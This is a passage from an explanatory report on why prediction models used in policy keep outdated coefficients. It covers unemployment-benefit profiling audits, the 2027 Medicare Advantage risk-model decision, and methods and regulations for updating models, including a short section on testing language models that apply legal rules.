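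A few organisations asked CMS to wait for cost data from 2025. Milliman's *Assessment of Potential Enhancements to the Part D Risk Adjustment (RxHCC) Model* (2025) notes that the 2026 model used costs from 2023, so keeping it in the meantime would not have solved the problem. CMS went ahead with the drug model update, but its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) left the main health-plan model on data from 2018 and 2019. If the usual delay continues, the drug model will not use post-redesign costs until 2028, three years after the redesign began.

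### Modelling people's choices

Analysts use structural estimation to try to predict how people will respond to a policy change, which repricing leaves out. They model how people choose and include the policy as a variable in that choice. The Lucas critique is a warning about coefficients that mix the way people choose with the policy they face.

Suppose a claimant gains G − b from finding a job, where G is the weekly value of the job to them and b is the weekly benefit they give up. Searching hard enough to have a chance s of finding work in a given week costs cs²/2. The claimant chooses s to maximize s(G − b) − cs²/2, which gives

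s = (G − b) / c

Suppose past claimants with a benefit of $300 found work at a rate of 5% a week, and otherwise similar claimants with $400 did so at 4%. These rates imply that G = 800 and c = 10,000. If a law raises the benefit to $500, the model predicts a rate of 3%, so finding work would take 33 weeks on average, compared with 20 weeks at $300 and 25 at $400. A straight line through the averages at $300 and $400 would predict 30 weeks.

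The extra three weeks come from the theory, and the old data cannot confirm them. The estimates would also be wrong if people with the higher benefit had worse job prospects for some other reason. If everyone had received $300, the analyst could not have separated G from c. Models with explicit choices and expectations can be unstable too, as Estrella and Fuhrer found for some models of the US economy.

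Jacob Marschak pointed out in a 1953 essay that a policy question may require knowing only part of the structure. If the new benefit were $350, the agency could estimate a rate between 4% and 5% without knowing G or c. It could also predict the effect of a new 25% tax on a $400 benefit, which would leave the claimant with $300. If claimants care only about the amount they keep, the rate will be 5%, as it was for the many past claimants who faced an equivalent choice without the tax.

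### Looking for relations that survived earlier changes

Invariant prediction uses past changes as a guide to future ones. The analyst divides the records into environments, such as years or regions, and looks for inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) assumes that

outcome = g(causal inputs, noise)

where the function g and the distribution of the noise are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the causal inputs. The inputs themselves can have any distribution.

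The method tests every set of inputs and keeps the inputs that appear in every set that passes. In the example of outdated skills, suppose the agency has recorded tenure and skills in two regions. In both regions, tenure adds 0.4 weeks per year and skills add 6 weeks per point, but the link between tenure and skills is 0.1 points per year in the first region and 0.02 in the second.

| Inputs in the regression | Coefficients, first region | Coefficients, second region |
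|---|---|---|
| Tenure only | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Skills only | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Tenure and skills | 0.4 and 6 | 0.4 and 6 |

With enough data, only the last set passes. A regression on both inputs would have remained valid after the retraining law, because the law weakened the link between tenure and skills without changing their effects.

If the agency had never recorded skills, no set would pass, because skills would be part of the noise and correlated with tenure. The environments also have to differ in relevant ways. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) explains that the test covers only the environments in the data and its power depends on them. If the two regions were alike, every set would pass, including tenure alone, and the analyst would not learn which relation is stable.

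*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) repeats the central condition that nothing changes the mechanism behind the outcome. Suppose a new law pays employers to train the people they hire, so that each point of outdated skills adds only 1.2 weeks instead of 6. The formula with tenure and skills passed every test on past data, but it now overstates the effect of skills by a factor of five. Data from the old regions could not have revealed this weakness, because the regions differed only in how skills were linked to tenure.

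*Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (2024) relaxes the condition by letting the coefficients differ between environments, as long as the noise has the same distribution. This can help identify which inputs affect the outcome. But it cannot provide the coefficients for a new environment, and the agency needs those on 1 July.

*Anchor regression* (2018) takes a less strict approach. It uses a recorded variable, the anchor, that shifts the rest of the system but is not affected by it, such as region. The coefficients minimize

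average of (error unrelated to the anchor)² + κ × average of (error predictable from the anchor)²

With κ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger κ gives up some accuracy in the old data so that the average error differs less between regions. In a linear model, the result protects against shifts of the same kind as those between the regions, but up to √κ times as large. For example, if average skills differed by half a point between regions, κ = 4 would cover a difference of one point. It would not cover the law under which employers are paid for training, because that law changes a coefficient rather than shifting the average of a variable.

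### Keeping the legal rule outside the model

A model can also be designed so that a new law affects as little of it as possible. The agency could estimate only how quickly claimants find work, and put the legal limit on benefit into the software as a separate number. If 5% of the remaining claimants find work each week, the probability of exhausting the benefit is

0.95^(maximum weeks)

If 5% of the remaining claimants leave benefits each week, 26% will reach a 26-week limit and 36% will reach a 20-week limit. The agency could not study an extension to 39 weeks by recomputing old claims, but 14% would reach that limit if the weekly rate stays at 5% after week 26.

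The limit may affect how hard people search. If the shorter benefit raises the weekly rate to 5.5%, the share who exhaust it is 32% instead of 36%. Separating the rate from the limit lets the agency check the rate long before anyone reaches the limit. Following 400 new claimants for five weeks gives an estimate with a standard error of about half a percentage point, which is precise enough to detect a large response but not a rise from 5% to 5.5%.

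### Preparing for the worst case

If the agency can only give a range for a coefficient, it can choose the value that minimizes the largest possible error. Suppose the coefficient for tenure is 0.5 now and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 after a new law. The value to choose is then the midpoint, 0.3. The table gives the resulting increase in average squared error when tenure has a standard deviation of five years.

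| Coefficient used | True coefficient stays at 0.5 | Falls to 0.3 | Falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The midpoint reduces the largest increase in error from 4 to 1, but makes predictions worse if the law has no effect. If the coefficient can only stay the same or fall to 0.1, the midpoint has the lower average error only when the chance of the fall is above 25%. A wider range gives more protection but adds more error in ordinary conditions. The range has to come from outside knowledge, like the limits that Valdrighi and colleagues placed on refused applicants' chances of repaying, and the protection fails if the true coefficient is outside the range.

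The agency can instead keep the predictions unchanged and use them more carefully. If the tenure coefficient could be wrong by 0.2, the prediction for someone with 20 years in their last job could be wrong by 2 weeks relative to someone with the average of ten years. If the threshold for a course is 20 weeks, a caseworker could decide whether to offer the course to anyone with 20 years of tenure and a prediction between 18 and 22 weeks. The margin should be smaller for people closer to the average, unless the intercept is also in doubt.

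When the possible error is large, the agency may have to suspend the model for the people whom the law affects. If a law on retraining applies only to workers with at least ten years of tenure, the agency can keep using the model for everyone else. Caseworkers who take over the suspended decisions also make errors, and they may predict the new law's effects no better than the model does. They should record whom they help, so that the agency can later separate the effect of the law from the effect of their decisions.

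The agency should also decide in advance what will end the suspension, such as a given number of outcomes from claims old enough to have finished. Otherwise the suspension can easily become permanent.

### Language models that take the policy as input

An agency can also separate the rule from the rest of the decision by giving a language model the current text of the law and the facts of a case, and asking it for a decision. When the law changes, staff replace the text and do not have to retrain the model. This is useful when the facts are in letters or case notes, which ordinary software cannot easily use. If the rule is a formula and the facts are already in a database, ordinary code is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

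Replacing the text of the old rule with the new one does not guarantee that the model will follow the new rule. The training data may contain many examples of the old rule, and the new law can have exceptions or transitional provisions, such as different treatment for a claim made on 30 June and decided in July.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether a model applies the new text of a rule. Suppose a law changes the correct decision in 50 of 1,000 past cases. A model that applied the old rule perfectly would still be 95% accurate. The agency should measure accuracy separately in the 50 cases that should change and the 950 that should not. It can also test the model with an invented rule, such as a limit of 101 days. In cases where that limit changes the decision, a correct answer is unlikely to come from a real law in the training data.

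A model that applies every rule correctly still lacks some of the information needed to predict an outcome. An analyst can work out from the text of the Inflation Reduction Act who pays for a $20,000 drug, but not whether 60 or 75 of every 100 patients will take it. Similarly, a 20-week limit determines when a benefit ends, but not how hard people will look for work before then.

A language model might estimate the response from studies of earlier reforms in its training data. The agency could use that estimate as a prior and give it less weight as outcomes arrive. To set the initial weight, the agency would have to compare the model's forecasts with the results of reforms that took place after its training data ended, because for older reforms the model may simply be reproducing the published result.

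## Why do outdated coefficients stay in use?

Many agencies keep old coefficients long after they could have replaced them. In the US unemployment system, states often lacked the staff or money to refit their models, and nobody required them to. In Medicare, officials had a refitted model ready for 2027 but withdrew it after insurers objected.

### Unemployment profiling

A 1993 federal law requires US states to predict which claimants will exhaust their unemployment benefits. *Unemployment Insurance* (2007), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that 45 of 53 states and territories used statistical models to make these predictions.

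The Department of Labor recommended checking the models about every three years and adjusting them if necessary. But 18 states had not adjusted the weights since 1999 or earlier, and 12 of those had never done so. Thirty had never changed the variables. (Sullivan and colleagues, whose survey supplied these figures, count 17 agencies that had never updated their models, perhaps because they defined an update differently.)

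Some models had deteriorated badly. A researcher told GAO that one state's model had been little better than random selection before an update. Illinois's model had generally stayed accurate but relied on outdated occupation codes. As a result, it no longer identified people in some occupations with a high risk of exhausting their benefits, and it selected people in others with no such risk.

California's model underestimated how many claimants would exhaust their benefits, although this does little harm if a state only needs to rank them.

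Sullivan and colleagues measured how much revised models improved predictions of which claimants would exhaust their benefits. In Arkansas, 49.9% of claimants did, so the researchers took the 49.9% with the highest scores and checked what share of them had exhausted their benefits. The share was 54.6% with the state's own model and 57.6% with a revised one, or about 780 more people correctly identified out of 26,273. Across nine agencies, the gain ranged from 0.3 percentage points in Texas to 4.7 in West Virginia. Some of the new models also had different variables, so new coefficients alone might have produced smaller gains.

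Even a perfect ranking would have helped few people in some states. According to GAO, Arkansas referred only 2% of profiled claimants to services between 2002 and 2006, compared with 52% in Washington. A state with very few places to offer has little reason to spend money on choosing who gets them.

Officials gave GAO more practical reasons. California had more urgent uses for its administrative funds. Wisconsin had nobody who could revise the model, either on its staff or at a state university. Texas lacked the historical data to test some possible inputs, and its application form did not ask about others, such as the number of dependents. The Department of Labor offered advice but did not require updates or routinely monitor the models.

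In the profiling software described in AJLA's *Statistical Model Coefficients Maintenance*, an administrator can change a coefficient by clicking "Edit" next to it. The harder part is working out the new value and checking that it is better than the old one, and the agency needs someone to do that.

### What changed after the first audit

Eleven years later, GAO's *Reemployment Services* (2018) found much the same problems. In a 2014 questionnaire, 20 of 34 responding states said they had not updated the data in their profiling systems since before 2008. This evidence is incomplete because many states did not reply.

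GAO also interviewed officials in nine states, six of which used statistical models. The Department of Labor gave technical help only to states that asked for it. Four of the six had no process for checking whether their models worked, so they might not have known they needed help.

One state had a sophisticated machine-learning model, but nobody knew how to update it after its developer left. The state replaced it with a simpler one, which took an official months to build. Another state said it had not updated its model in over 25 years. That figure may be slightly exaggerated, since it would make the model older than the 1993 law. The Department of Labor built that state a new model and delivered it in March 2017. By June 2018 the state still wasn't using it, because it wanted to finish modernizing its computer system first.

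A third state had never updated its model and ran it only to comply with federal law. It switched to a questionnaire covering, for example, whether claimants have a résumé and how many interviews they have had in the past month. Staff review the scoring every year and can easily change it. The questionnaire may predict exhaustion less accurately than a good regression, but caseworkers can also use it to see what kind of help a claimant needs.

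GAO made three recommendations, and the Department of Labor has carried out two. GAO reports that the department created a monitoring tool to ask states when they last updated their models and how often they plan to. By October 2022, the department had used it in only five states. The third recommendation was to update the guidance on which methods states may use. The department had not finished this as of April 2026, and officials expected to publish the guidance in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

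The old guidance matters because states disagree about what it allows. One state changed the outcome its model predicts, with the Department of Labor's support. An official in another state wanted to make a similar change but believed it was forbidden. The department's *Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Allotments and Operating Guidance* (2026), issued in July, still refers states to a 1994 letter for the profiling requirements. It also encourages them to offer services to a larger share of claimants. If a state can serve nearly everyone, the accuracy of its ranking matters much less.

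### The Medicare Advantage update

Medicare Advantage lets people get their Medicare coverage through a private insurer. For each member, CMS pays the insurer a base rate multiplied by the member's risk score, which comes from a regression like the one for drug plans. CMS fits the regression to spending in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly.

CMS estimated the current coefficients from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. It introduced them in 2024 and phased them in over three years, so by the time they applied in full, the spending data were seven years old. In January 2026, CMS proposed re-estimating them for 2027 with 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, while keeping the same list of diagnoses and other inputs.

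In April, CMS decided to keep the old coefficients for another year, but adopted new ones for drug plans. CMS said insurers needed more time to adjust to the model it had just finished phasing in. It also acknowledged that a model becomes less accurate as it ages, and that waiting would make the eventual change larger.

CMS defended the old model as still accurate by its usual standard, that predicted costs for a group should be between 90% and 110% of actual costs. This is a loose standard for a payment formula. If the model predicted 108% of a group's actual costs, it would still meet the standard, but an insurer whose members all belonged to that group would be paid 8% too much.

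The main argument for the update was that medical practice and record-keeping had changed since 2019. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, supported the update because the old data predated the pandemic and did not match current rules for documenting diagnoses.

According to CMS, the coefficients changed mainly because doctors in traditional Medicare now record more diagnoses. Suppose they used to record a disease in 10 of every 100 patients, who each cost an extra $4,000. They now also record it in five milder cases, which each cost an extra $1,000. The average extra cost falls to $3,000, even though nobody's treatment has changed. An insurer that records all 15 cases would receive $60,000 with the old coefficient and $45,000 with the new one.

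CMS corrects part of this problem every year through normalisation, which divides all scores by the projected average score in traditional Medicare. The divisor for 2027 is 1.079. Like a recalibration, normalisation can correct the average but not the relative sizes of the coefficients.

### Insurers' objections and the skin-substitute problem

Few critics opposed using newer data in principle, and AHIP (2026), the insurers' main trade association, supported it. But many organisations wanted CMS to delay the change or phase it in. They warned that a sudden drop in payments would destabilise smaller insurers and lead to higher premiums or fewer benefits. The National Health Council (2026) pointed out that several other changes to the payment formula would take effect at the same time.

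The strongest technical objection concerned skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. Traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from about $1 billion in 2021 to over $10 billion in 2024, the year whose data CMS wanted to use for the new coefficients. New payment rules then cut their prices by about 90% starting in 2026, so the new model would have reflected prices that no longer applied.

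The error would also have affected people who never used these products, because CMS divides every coefficient by average spending. Suppose the average is normally $12,000 and kidney disease adds $3,000, which gives a coefficient of 0.25. If skin substitutes raise the average by 2%, to $12,240, the coefficient falls to 0.245. Once the price of skin substitutes drops and the average returns to $12,000, an insurer receives only $2,941 for kidney disease.

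Insurers had already benefited from the opposite error. MedPAC estimated that skin substitutes made the 2026 base rate about 2% too high, while the coefficients came from 2019, before the surge. In the example, an insurer would have received 0.25 × $12,240 = $3,060.

MedPAC suggested repricing the 2024 records before fitting the model, as CMS did with prescriptions for its drug-plan model. CMS tested this by cutting the recorded prices of skin substitutes by 90%. The table compares both versions of the new model with the old one for all Medicare Advantage members with each kind of condition.

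| Condition | Coefficient, proposed model | Coefficient, repriced | Average risk score, proposed model | Average risk score, repriced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.0% | −4.3% | −4.9% |
| Heart disease | −1.1% | −1.1% | −5.0% | −5.6% |
| Lung disease | −14.3% | −12.5% | −5.7% | −6.0% |
| Kidney disease | −14.3% | −10.7% | −6.0% | −6.3% |
| Skin conditions | +42.9% | +9.5% | +8.1% | −1.3% |

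(The changes in coefficients seem to come from figures rounded to two decimal places, so small differences mean little. For kidney disease, the gap between −14.3% and −10.7% could be the difference between 0.24 and 0.25.)

The critics were right that the 2024 prices greatly inflated the coefficient for skin conditions. But repricing would not have prevented the fall in other scores. Before normalisation, repricing would have made the average score across all members 0.1% lower than in the proposed model. The scores of people with diabetes fall even though the diabetes coefficient does not, because their scores also depend on age, sex and other conditions.

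This test weakens the case for keeping the old coefficients. CMS had already fitted a model that largely corrected the problem with skin substitutes. It called the proposed model sound and attributed the delay to insurers' need for time.

### How much money was at stake?

The final announcement raised payments for 2027 by 2.48%, compared with 0.09% in the proposal. Faster growth in health costs accounted for a small part of the difference, according to the breakdown CMS published, although Axios' *Private Medicare plans get a break* (2026) attributed the increase to it.

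| Part of the payment change | Proposed | Final | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the base rate | 4.97% | 5.33% | +0.36 |
| Updated local cost data | Not yet known | −0.17% | −0.17 |
| Quality ratings | −0.03% | −0.03% | 0 |
| Risk model and normalisation | −3.32% | −1.12% | +2.20 |
| Limits on which diagnoses count | −1.53% | −1.53% | 0 |
| Total | 0.09% | 2.48% | +2.39 |

The final −1.12% comes entirely from normalisation, because the coefficients stayed the same. The proposed −3.32% combines new coefficients with their own normalisation factor. Keeping the old model therefore accounts for 2.20 of the 2.39 points. CMS valued the 2.48% increase at over $13 billion, so the 2.20 points are worth roughly $11.5 billion.

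Other published figures include other changes. Wakely (2026), in an analysis published by AHIP, put the effect of the proposed model at −4.85%. This is the sum of CMS's −3.32% and −1.53%, so it appears to include the limits on diagnoses, which CMS kept. Reports of an increase of nearly 5% include 2.5 points for the continued rise CMS expects in insurers' risk scores.

Insurers had a strong interest in the outcome. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments as CMS Backs Off* (2026) describes a lobbying effort that included thousands of identical letters to CMS. It also cites MedPAC's estimate that Medicare pays 14% more ($76 billion a year) for people in Medicare Advantage plans than it would for similar people in traditional Medicare. The old coefficients explain only part of that gap. Insurers also record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do, and new coefficients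 would not stop that practice.

According to Healthcare Dive, CMS officials denied that the decision was a handout and said insurers did not get everything they wanted. The limits on diagnoses partly support this. The people who would have gained from the update, mainly taxpayers, were much less organised than those who would have lost, though lobbying doesn't prove that the objections were wrong.

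### Are the reasons for delay good ones?

The cost of an update is a weak reason for delay in Medicare, because billions of dollars depend on the coefficients and CMS had already done the work. It is a better reason for a state that offers services to 2% of claimants, but even that state could check each year, at little expense, whether high-scoring claimants still exhaust their benefits more often than others.

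A lack of expertise makes it hard for an agency to update coefficients, but it is also a reason to choose a model that the agency can maintain. A regression with ten documented inputs may be more accurate after five years than a complex model that nobody can refit. An agency that hires a contractor to build a model should also pay for updates and keep the code.

Stable rules are useful when people must plan around them. Medicare insurers set premiums and benefits before the year starts, and an unexpected payment cut may lead some to withdraw from an area. But waiting until the spending data are at least eight years old and then replacing all the coefficients at once is not very stable. Smaller, regular updates would be easier to plan for.

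CMS could also have phased in the new model. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), a group that supports Medicare Advantage, suggested this if CMS would not delay the model. If each score in 2027 had been half from the old model and half from the new, payments would have been about 1.1 points lower than they will be, compared with 2.2 points lower under the new model alone. CMS already blends two models in this way for a programme that serves frail older people.

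One commenter wanted CMS to finalise major changes two years before they take effect. That would give insurers more time but also make the data older. A model fitted to 2024 spending could not have been used until 2028.

Another argument for fixed coefficients is that they keep scores comparable over time. If the average predicted claim falls from 17 weeks to 16 after a benefit agency updates its formula, the fall could come from a change in the claimants or from the new weights. The agency can separate the two by scoring the same claimants with both formulas. It can also keep publishing the old score for statistics while using the new one for decisions.

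The risk of refitting too soon depends on the data. A small state that refits its model on a few hundred claims may well make it worse, as the studies of small samples found. CMS has far more records, so random error is a minor concern, but adding more records from 2024 would not have removed the inflated prices. The agency instead needs to look for unusual changes in spending and correct them. MedPAC recommended doing this, then refitting the model again once data with the new prices were available.

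### What oversight asks for

Regulators can reduce neglect by requiring checks, but they can also discourage updates by making every change slow to approve.

US bank regulators leave most of the decision to the bank. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

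SR 26-2 advises banks to compare a model's predictions with outcomes and to monitor changes in products, clients and markets. If performance differs meaningfully from what the bank expected, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The guidance sets no threshold for the difference, no age limit for coefficients, and no rule for choosing among the three remedies.

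The guidance is also not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It applies to ordinary regressions and to AI models, except generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which it excludes because they are new and changing quickly.

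Under SR 26-2, a coefficient update is part of maintaining the model. The guidance lets the bank decide how thoroughly to test the update and doesn't require a regulator's approval. A bank can therefore act quickly after a change such as pandemic relief, but it can also do very little.

Prediction models that count as medical devices face stricter rules. In the US, the manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which could include new coefficients. But since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without another application.

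In its December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow the manufacturer to re-estimate the intercept every year on at least 2,000 new patients, provided the calibration slope stays between 0.9 and 1.1 in a separate test. Adding a new blood test as an input would be outside this plan and could need a new review.

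The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers of these systems must collect and analyse data on their performance for as long as they are in use, and organisations that use the systems must monitor them too. The rules for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

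Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Providers of systems for credit scoring and public benefits generally carry out this assessment themselves. A change that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment does not count as substantial. A planned yearly refit could therefore count as maintenance, while an unplanned one might require a new assessment if it affected compliance. Lawyers disagree about whether a simple regression counts as an AI system under the Act.

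| System | How it treats new coefficients | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment profiling | Maintenance, recommended every few years | The state |
| Medicare Advantage | A change in payment policy | CMS, after at least 30 days of public comment |
| SR 26-2 | Maintenance, with testing suited to the risk | The bank |
| US medical devices | Maintenance if an approved plan covers it, otherwise possibly a new review | The FDA |
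| EU AI Act, credit and benefits | Maintenance if planned, otherwise possibly a new assessment | Usually the provider |

The device and EU rules both reward an organisation for deciding in advance how it will update a model. If CMS had done this for Medicare, announcing in 2024 that it would refit the coefficients every two years and reprice any service whose cost had changed sharply, insurers could have planned for the update and would have had less reason to call it disruptive.

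The EU AI Act may also create an incentive to leave old models alone. It generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when its rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply by a later deadline, but private lenders have no such deadline. New coefficients alone may not count as a significant design change, but a lender that is unsure might keep the old ones.
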